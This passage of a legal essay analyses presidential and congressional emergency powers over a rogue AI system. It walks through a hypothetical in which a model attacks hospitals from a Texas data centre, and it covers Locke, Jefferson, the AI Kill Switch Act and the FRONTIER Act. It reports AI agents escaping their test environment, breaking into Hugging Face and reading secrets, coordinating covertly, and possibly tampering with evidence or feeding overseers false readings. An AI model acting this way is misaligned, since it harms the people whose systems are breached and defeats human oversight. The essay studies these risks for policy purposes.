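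Webster's test from the *Caroline* affair requires that the situation leave no choice of means. A President who could disable the servers remotely, or persuade the landlord to switch them off, would still have a choice. He would also have to consider the night staff in the building and how the host country might respond. The missile might also fail to stop the system. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the system could be running at small sites that nobody has found.

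The War Powers Resolution would give the President 48 hours to report the strike, and Congress would be back by then. A court would probably never rule on whether the strike was justified. The owners of the Sudanese factory struck in 1998 couldn't get a court to decide that question, and the owners of a foreign data centre would have the same problem. On the stricter view of the President's powers, the strike is defensible only if every gentler option has failed, but he would mostly judge that himself.

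### Running the laboratory

By Sunday night, the President's advisers might want to take over the company. They could argue that only its engineers understand the model and that the clean-up will take months.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a crisis in which a model improves itself faster than people can supervise it. They recommend that the government halt work on the model, secure its weights and convene experts within the first 48 hours. In the longer run, they expect the United States would probably nationalise the development of such systems.

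Guarding the weights and running the company are very different legal acts. Agents could guard the weights until Monday on much the same grounds that would let them enter the Texas building. Running the company for months would be like Truman's attempt to run the steel mills, and the Defense Production Act wouldn't allow it. Congress would also be back in session, so the President could no longer claim there was no time to wait for it.

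A cautious President could try the kind of brief seizure that Justice Frankfurter declined to rule out in 1952. He would take control only until Congress met, promise to pay the owners, and immediately send Congress a bill authorizing the seizure. If Congress didn't pass it, the seizure would end automatically.

### Does a threat to the state change the steel case?

*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 article in The New Republic, argues that the steel case wouldn't stop a President from intervening in AI companies because, unlike steel mills, they may be building "a potential threat to the existence of the state". It proposes an executive order that would put government-appointed directors on the companies' boards. The directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and would report on the risks. The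 order would lapse after a year unless the President renewed it, and Congress could override it. The article says this would be collecting intelligence, not taking property, because the owners would keep their companies.

The distinction has some merit, because the copies in Texas are hurting people, which a mill on strike does not do. That difference helps a President who wants to switch off the copies this weekend, as do Burton's exception for threatened attacks and the *Caltex* rule.

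The President's inherent power to act against immediate threats doesn't help him put directors on company boards for a year. The article concedes that the AI it warns about may be years away, so Congress would have years to pass a law. The article also relies on Congress's ability to override the order, but the President could veto the override, which is the position Truman put Congress in. The directors' right to read everything would amount to a continuing search of private records, and the government could get much of the same information by using its statutory power to demand it from industry. The argument would also justify too much. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could threaten the state as well, and nobody thinks the President may put his own people on its board without a statute.

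Finally, the article suggests that in a true emergency the President could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln ignored Chief Justice Taney. This is a claim of prerogative, a power to act outside the law, so it abandons the argument that the President would be acting legally. Lincoln is also a poor precedent, because he defied one judge sitting in Maryland and never a decision of the full Supreme Court.

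### If the facts were different

In the first variation, the model hasn't escaped or attacked hospitals, but the developer's tests suggest that it could. *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for such dangers with a method that intelligence agencies use to track signs of an approaching threat. It argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make this a national priority. That may be right as policy, but a 5 per cent chance of disaster at some unknown date is a reason to pass a law, and doesn't show that the President can't wait two days for Congress. Cato adds that a laboratory's own warning shouldn't trigger emergency powers unless someone independent has checked it.

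The President's case would be much stronger if engineers could show that the model was copying itself to computers outside the building and would be impossible to stop by Sunday. Since 2002, OLC has stretched "imminent" to cover threats that the government may soon lose its chance to stop. That reading is easier to defend here, because the engineers could show a judge what was happening, and the government could act by cutting a network cable in one room instead of killing someone.

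President Trump has claimed broader authority. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart President, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). Inherent authority gives very little support for stopping things that are only potentially bad, and his administration's orders against Anthropic relied on statutes.

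If a foreign military were directing the copies, the President would be in a stronger legal position. He could use IEEPA to block the foreign government's property and its dealings with American companies, and he could much more plausibly claim a threat of war under the Communications Act. Madison's power to repel sudden attacks would clearly apply, so a strike on the foreign servers would be easier to justify. His position at home would change less. The foreign military's misuse of the Texas operator's machines wouldn't make the operator an enemy, and under *Milligan* and the steel case the President couldn't try its managers in a military court or run its business.

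The President might also not know in time that an AI system was responsible. A capable agent could leave false clues, and the government could start a war if it wrongly blamed another country for a software failure.

### Can an AI system make an "attack"?

If nobody is directing the copies, the power to repel sudden attacks may not apply. The argument for applying it anyway rests on its purpose. The delegates of 1787 wanted somebody to be able to respond before the legislature could meet, and a hospital without electricity needs help just as urgently whether a general or a computer program caused the outage. Soldiers may shoot down an incoming missile without knowing who fired it or whether the launch was an accident. Requiring a human enemy would also leave the President with the least power in the first hours, when nobody can tell whether spies, criminals or no one is behind the damage.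 A government lawyer would surely quote Grier, who wrote that Lincoln had to meet the war in the form in which it came.

On the other hand, everyone who discussed attacks in 1787 had people in mind. The laws of war are written for enemies who can negotiate, surrender or be taken prisoner, which a model can't do in any sense the law recognises. Hurricanes and epidemics also kill suddenly, but Congress deals with them through ordinary legislation, and they don't give the President war powers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. It would have made no sense to treat that as an attack on the United States and respond with military force.

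Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In an adversarial incident, the system works against the people trying to stop it and adapts to what they do. An accidental incident comes from the way systems interact, for instance when many agents trade or compete faster than people can supervise them, and it ends when somebody breaks the connection between them. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident in the ordinary sense, with no system working against the people trying to fix it. A court could reasonably treat a system as attacking if it kept breaking into hospitals and defeating attempts to remove it. The judge could base that finding on the system's behavior without deciding whether software has intentions.

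Even if the President can call an AI system's actions an attack, that should give him only limited powers. The decision in the *Prize Cases* depended on the difference between fighting the attackers and imposing the burdens of war on other people, and the same distinction works well for AI. The President may treat copies of the system as attackers in order to stop them, but that shouldn't give him wartime rights over the developer, its customers or the country where a server is located. At home, he can usually stop a machine without calling the event an attack. He needs to call it one mainly to justify a missile strike, which is also where a mistake would do the most damage.

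### The Hugging Face intrusion

Something like the first hours of this weekend has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The agents were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute, found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved.

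Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 secrets stored there.

This was a real and sudden intrusion by a system outside its developer's control, but it would not have justified using inherent authority. In these accounts, the intrusion harmed data and computer security but did not endanger patients or cut power to cities. The President would also have had nothing left to stop, because Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face told the public before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI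 confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion. On 23 July, a White House official said that the President's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Even if officials had known on the first day, a warrant and a call to OpenAI would have been enough.

The incident is more useful as evidence about timing. In an attack on hospitals, too, the victims might not know what they were fighting, and the developer might not know that its model was involved. The President can't give the developer orders until he knows which company it is.

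It also weakens the assumption that a judge can rely on the developer for the facts. The agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, so a system with such access might be able to interfere with the evidence. Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what the agents did later in the month rests mainly on the company's own report.

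The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, might not have covered the intrusion either. It would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents, but only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it might have to make that argument during an attack.

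### How prepared is the government?

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues found that the government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risks. They recommended a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with employees at the leading companies, inspectors inside those companies, written response plans and drills. Many of these measures are meant to detect threats early. Early warning would help the President more than a bolder theory of his powers, because he could go to a judge with a day's notice or to Congress with a week's.

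President Trump's June 2026 order also told agencies to plan for the security of frontier models. A White House official has said that the framework for reviewing models before release is finished, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Ted Lieu's office. Such a review might catch a dangerous model before the public gets it, but it would not have caught OpenAI's agents, which escaped during the company's own testing.

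Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Their list of failures suggests that officials would need to know in advance where the servers are, who can open the building, how long the generators will run and which companies own the cables. They also point out that a capable system could deceive or pressure the people who would order the shutdown, or send them false readings so that nobody thinks one is necessary. Legal power would be of little use to a President who didn't know there was a threat.

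## Should emergency power over AI be left to the President or written into law?

Congress would probably do better to write the power into law, as long as the law is narrow and the power expires quickly. The main argument against this, which is more than three centuries old, is that nobody can write a rule for a danger nobody has foreseen. That argument applies well to AI, because members of Congress can't know what a frontier model will be able to do in two years.

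Almost everyone in the debate expects the President to act first in a sudden crisis. They disagree about whether he should do so under a statute, under the Constitution alone, or by breaking the law and asking for forgiveness.

### Locke on fires and good princes

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic argument for unwritten power in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defined prerogative as a ruler's power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it".

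Locke argued that government exists to preserve the people. Legislatures are large, slow and not always in session, and they can't foresee every accident, so an executive who followed the law rigidly might harm the people. Locke's example was a man who pulls down an innocent neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading. Chief Justice Vinson used much the same example when the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners of the Manila oil depots. Locke concluded that the executive needs discretion, and that people will tolerate it while he uses it for their benefit.

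Locke also saw the problem with this. People let a good prince break the law because they trust him, and later princes cite his acts as precedent for serving themselves. Locke quoted a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. He also named no judge to decide whether an act served the public good when ruler and people disagreed. The people could only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant rebellion. Americans can vote a President out or impeach him, but either would come long after he had wiped a company's servers.

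Locke argued that people can define part of the prerogative by law without taking anything that rightly belonged to the prince. On his theory, Congress could pass a statute on AI emergencies, and the President's discretion should shrink to the cases the statute failed to foresee.

### Breaking the law and admitting it

In September 1810 the writer John Colvin asked the retired Thomas Jefferson whether officials in a free country must sometimes go beyond the law. Jefferson replied that obeying written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one, because to lose the country "by a scrupulous adherence to written law" would be to lose the law as well. He cited his own administration, which bought military supplies without an appropriation after a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake* in 1807, then told Congress and got its approval.

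In his 1810 letter, Jefferson wrote that an officer who breaks the law out of necessity does so "at his own peril" and must throw himself on the justice of his country. He confined this excuse to people in high positions on great occasions, and he didn't claim that necessity makes an act lawful. The letter is therefore consistent with what he told Congress in 1801, when he said the navy could not go beyond defence without Congress's approval.

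The law professor Oren Gross turned this into a full theory in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He assumes that officials will break the law in some emergencies, whatever it provides. If judges then stretch the law to approve those actions, later officials can use the stretched rule in ordinary times. Gross would rather keep the rule intact and have officials break it openly. The public would decide afterwards whether to forgive them, perhaps through an act of Congress, a pardon, or a jury that refuses to convict. Because officials couldn't be sure of forgiveness, they would hesitate to break the law without a very good reason.

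Presidents almost never admit to breaking the law. In its opinions since 1945, OLC has repeatedly claimed that what the President wanted to do was lawful. Presidents also face less legal risk than in Jefferson's day, because they now have broad immunity from damages suits and prosecution. Ratification is a weak test too. Congress usually votes while people are still frightened, and in 1861 it approved Lincoln's orders in a law that also raised soldiers' pay.

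Gross's model works best for a single act with an obvious beginning and end. If an agent entered the Texas data centre without legal authority because patients were dying, switched off the machines and reported himself the next day, a jury could judge the act fairly. A secret operation that lasted for months on thousands of private computers would be much harder to judge, because most of the owners would never learn about it and so could not decide whether to forgive it.

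### Is necessity part of the Constitution?

Lincoln made a different argument from Jefferson's in his message to Congress of 4 July 1861. He had suspended habeas corpus, and critics told him that a President sworn to execute the laws should not break one. Lincoln asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted, and the government itself collapse, to save that one. He suggested that he would break his oath if he let the government fall when disregarding a single law might save it. But he immediately added that he didn't believe he had violated any law, since the Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion.

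Michael Stokes Paulsen turned Lincoln's question into a constitutional doctrine in *The Constitution of Necessity* (2004). He argues that applying the Constitution should not destroy it, so where two readings are possible, officials should reject one that would destroy the country. He relies heavily on the President's oath to "preserve, protect and defend the Constitution", which no other official swears in those words. He believes it gives the President the power, and even the duty, to put the nation's survival above particular constitutional provisions. If an AI system really threatened that survival, the President could, on Paulsen's view, stop it without a statute authorizing him to act, and a statute forbidding it could hardly bind him.

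But the President's oath to carry out the office doesn't expand its powers. Justice Black made a similar point about the Take Care Clause in the steel case, and Justice Davis had already rejected the argument from national survival in *Milligan*. The framers also wrote a specific emergency rule for habeas corpus and limited it to rebellion and invasion, which they would have had little reason to do if necessity already overrode every constitutional limit.

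Paulsen's theory is especially risky for AI because respected people already describe it as a threat to everyone's life. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". If a warning like that were enough, the President would have the power of necessity for the whole decade. Paulsen could answer that the necessity must be real and immediate, but under his theory the President is the first to decide whether it is.

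### Trusting the President's judgment

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend broad executive power in emergencies without relying on a doctrine of necessity. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that courts and Congress should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and can act quickly and in secret. They argue that judges, who know less, can't reliably tell necessary measures from unnecessary ones and so will block good measures along with bad ones. They also doubt that emergency measures usually become permanent. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they add that written limits don't effectively restrain Presidents. Congress passed several laws in the 1970s to do so, but Presidents adapted to them. They argue that politics is the real restraint, because a President needs the public's trust to get anything done.

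They are right about some of those laws. President Trump's lawyers found a way around the 60-day limit during the Iran war, and Congress rarely manages to end a national emergency. But the Supreme Court ruled against Trump on the tariffs and on the Chicago deployment, both times because of a statute's wording. Written limits seem to work better when a judge can apply them by reading the law than when the judge has to contradict the President about a danger. Politics is also a poor restraint on things the public can't see, and the developer of an AI model usually knows more about it than the government does.

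Trump has offered a much cruder version of this argument. In a September 2026 statement, according to The Korea Times, he called the efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart President. Posner and Vermeule's argument relies on a President's incentives and does not require him to be clever. Even if Trump is as strong and smart as he suggests, Locke's point about good princes still applies, because his successor will inherit whatever powers he establishes.

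Vice President JD Vance made a better argument the same day. He found it odd that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and suspected a Trojan horse. Large companies do sometimes favour rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This is a good reason for caution about licences and audits, but a weaker objection to an emergency shutdown power, because large companies would be the most likely to receive an order.

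### Do loose powers breed emergencies?

Justice Jackson wrote in 1952 that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies, meaning that a President who gains power by declaring a crisis will find more crises. Jules Lobel's *Emergency Power and the Decline of Liberalism* (1989) similarly argues that earlier Americans kept emergency government separate from normal government, but that this separation broke down in the twentieth century as Presidents came to use emergency statutes as everyday tools of foreign policy.

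*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, by Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, counts nine national emergencies that Trump declared in the first eight months of his second term. President Biden declared 11 in four years, which included a pandemic, so Trump's rate was about five times higher. Each declaration can unlock powers from a list of 137 statutory provisions. Goitein thinks most of the nine were ways to get around Congress on matters such as energy, tariffs and immigration. She also quotes Trump's 2019 remark about his border wall emergency, "I didn't need to do this."

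Goitein campaigns for tighter limits, and a count of declarations doesn't measure how much harm each one did. Still, the increase is very large, and it is hard to believe the number of real emergencies grew as fast. Goitein points out that Biden also tried to use an emergency power to cancel student debt after Congress had failed to act, so the habit isn't confined to one party.

Trump made all nine declarations under the National Emergencies Act, a written law that leaves "emergency" undefined, so her figures don't show that written powers are safer than unwritten ones. Leaders of the House majority have blocked votes to end those declarations, and courts have held or suggested that they can't review a President's decision to declare an emergency. Congress could make the same mistake with AI by letting a President act whenever he finds a "threat" and decide when it is over.

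A fixed time limit seems to work better. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that allowed this for 30 days unless Congress extended the period. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress didn't act. Goitein notes that none of the 137 provisions would have let him keep it. Congress did not extend the period, and the takeover ended on schedule.

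### How AI could enlarge the President's power

Most of this debate is about AI as a danger the President might stop, but Rozenshtein (2025) warns in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI will also make the President more powerful.

Rozenshtein argues that emergency power used to be limited mainly because emergencies ended. Once a war was over, the President's extra powers became harder to defend. With AI, hostile governments could attack American networks constantly, so a President might never have to admit that the emergency was over. He imagines an attack on the power grid after which the President invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and his inherent authority within hours, and AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic. The attack might end within 48 hours, but the government would keep the monitoring system for the next one. The government might also be using its own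 AI to determine what counts as a threat.

In another of his examples, a foreign system probes the grid during the night. An American military AI detects it, picks a counterattack from a list that officials approved in advance, and disables foreign air defences within three minutes. The President learns of it in the morning. Jefferson's and Gross's approaches both depend on an official who decides to break the law and then answers for it, but nobody made a decision that night. If Congress wants to control such operations, it has to regulate what officials may approve beforehand.

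Rozenshtein exaggerates when he writes that courts defer "almost automatically" once a President mentions national security and an emergency. The tariff and Chicago rulings, both issued after his October 2025 lecture, are evidence against this claim. He suggests that emergency declarations could lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and that an inspector general with technical staff could oversee the government's own AI. But he expects Presidents to veto limits on their power or read them narrowly.

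### Two shutdown bills

On 23 July 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary shut down an AI model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, sets out the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

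| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Built with computing power worth over $100 million, by a company that sells access and earns at least $500 million a year from the model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce Secretary |
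| Trigger | An incident that has happened, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in losses | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed kinds of conduct |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
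| Challenge | Request to the Secretary, who has five days to answer; review by the D.C. Circuit | Quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order; then a trial court in Washington and the D.C. Circuit |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary may act only after an incident "has occurred", so he couldn't order a shutdown based only on tests showing that a model was likely to attack hospitals. Yet one of the listed incidents is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. That might cover a fault as minor as an agent deleting the wrong files. The bill does require the Secretary's order to be proportionate to the incident, which gives a court a limit to enforce.

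The law's provisions for ending an order are also weak. The order has no expiry date, and a request for reconsideration doesn't suspend it. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. He must report to Congress, but Congress doesn't have to vote.

U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is better on both points. Its trigger is forward-looking, and every order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary can also restrict part of a model's use, or its use by particular people, so he could stop a dangerous function without turning off the whole product. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model. But he can issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination, and that is a long time for a company to lose its main product. The government's ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only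 18 days. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but may ignore the advice, and he can renew a final order without asking Congress.

Neither bill would do much about the Texas data centre. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would have to carry out the order itself. In the weekend emergency, the company already wants to stop the copies and can't. The FRONTIER Act also binds people who knowingly act together with the developer, but a landlord whose machines are running stolen or runaway copies isn't clearly doing that. Federal agents would still need a warrant or some inherent authority to enter the data centre.

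### What the exclusive clause would do

The FRONTIER Act summary makes these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This may be the summary's most important provision. A President who ignored the procedure and issued his own order would be acting against Congress's will, and so would no longer be in Jackson's zone of twilight.

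That would benefit anyone who fears improvised orders. But the clause might be both too broad and too easy to avoid. Under the sponsors' wording, a lawyer could argue that it stops agents from isolating a machine that is attacking a hospital, if they act because of the risk of mass deaths. Congress would be wise to state that the clause does not affect warrants or the defence of people in immediate danger. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to avoid the clause could give another reason for his order, such as the foreign intelligence risk that Howard Lutnick cited in June.

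The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for the largest risks. According to Lawfare, Charlie Bullock called the earlier Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He objected to its sweeping limits on state law and its limited protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are important to an emergency power because the government may otherwise have to rely on the company for evidence that its model is dangerous.

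Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it has been since the day it was introduced. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN, and the House soon left for the midterm campaign. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

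### Senator Sanders and the governors

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. This changed no law, because only the President can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed. Sanders wants Congress to pass his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. The bill hasn't moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, but the Democrats won both houses in November and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

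Sanders used the word "emergency" to get Congress to legislate, so his speech is consistent with the view that the legislature should decide, even though Presidents usually declare emergencies to avoid asking Congress. The speech still carries some risk, because a President will find it easier to declare a national emergency over AI if voters are used to hearing it called one. The declaration would give him powers over communications, transport and people's assets that have little to do with stopping a model.

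In a Cato Institute article mainly about state governors, Kevin Frazier fears that talk of catastrophe will make emergency powers seem normal before an emergency has happened. He wants legislatures to set limits now, because during the COVID-19 pandemic several states did so only after governors had used their powers. In 2021, for example, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

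Under Frazier's proposals, a governor would need objective findings, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved, to declare an AI emergency. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would require another vote and new evidence. The law would also list the tools available in an emergency and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

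Most of this would work for the President too. Automatic lapse is particularly useful because it avoids the problem *INS v. Chadha* created. Congress can write a power that ends after 14 days unless both houses pass a new law. The President would then have to persuade Congress to extend the power, and Congress would not need a two-thirds majority to end it.

Frazier's list of forbidden tools is harder to accept, because the government may need to seize the machines briefly if the operator of the Texas data centre refuses to help. A law could allow that for a few days and still forbid taking over the company. An automatic lapse could also let a dangerous model back online because Congress was deadlocked. But fourteen days is usually enough time to ask a judge for an injunction, and if the President can't persuade a judge or Congress by then, the case for acting may not be very strong.

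### A written power can still be abused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how the government can use a power written into law against a company it dislikes. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and about three weeks later, in late March 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* reports that she called the government's theory "Orwellian" and found Anthropic likely to win on several grounds, including retaliation for protected speech.

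Two weeks later, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation under the other statute. In their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought the harm was mainly financial and that the government's interests outweighed it. They postponed deciding whether the designation was lawful, then upheld it in September.

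A court reviewing a shutdown order may likewise weigh lost revenue against national security, so it matters which court hears the challenge. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which would normally work from the government's written record. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must first prove his case at a hearing, and the dispute then goes to a trial court. That would give the company a much better chance to show that officials had misunderstood its model or wanted to punish it.

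A written shutdown power would also be stronger than anything the government now has. The June export order covered only foreigners, but either bill would let a Secretary order a complete shutdown and enforce it with very large fines. If the Secretary targeted a company because it had criticised the President, even a provisional order could ruin the company before a court had finished reviewing the evidence.

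Leaving the power unwritten doesn't avoid these serious drawbacks. The FRONTIER Act's requirements for reasons, an expiry date and a hearing would all have helped Anthropic in June, when the government improvised with export law.

If an attack came and no law covered the response, the public would suffer most. Officials would spend the first hours looking for a statute that applied, and a cautious data centre operator might refuse an order that carried no legal penalty. A court might later rule that the officials had acted unlawfully, even if they had saved lives, and the next officials would then hesitate. If the court instead approved a vague inherent power because the facts were so frightening, later Presidents could use Gross's stretched rule in ordinary times.

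Any President would have strong leverage in negotiating such a law because he could veto it. A shutdown bill would give him power as well as limit it, so even a President who thinks he is a sufficient safeguard himself might sign one. He would have good reason to keep the bill's power to issue orders but insist that Congress remove the clause making those orders the only way to act.
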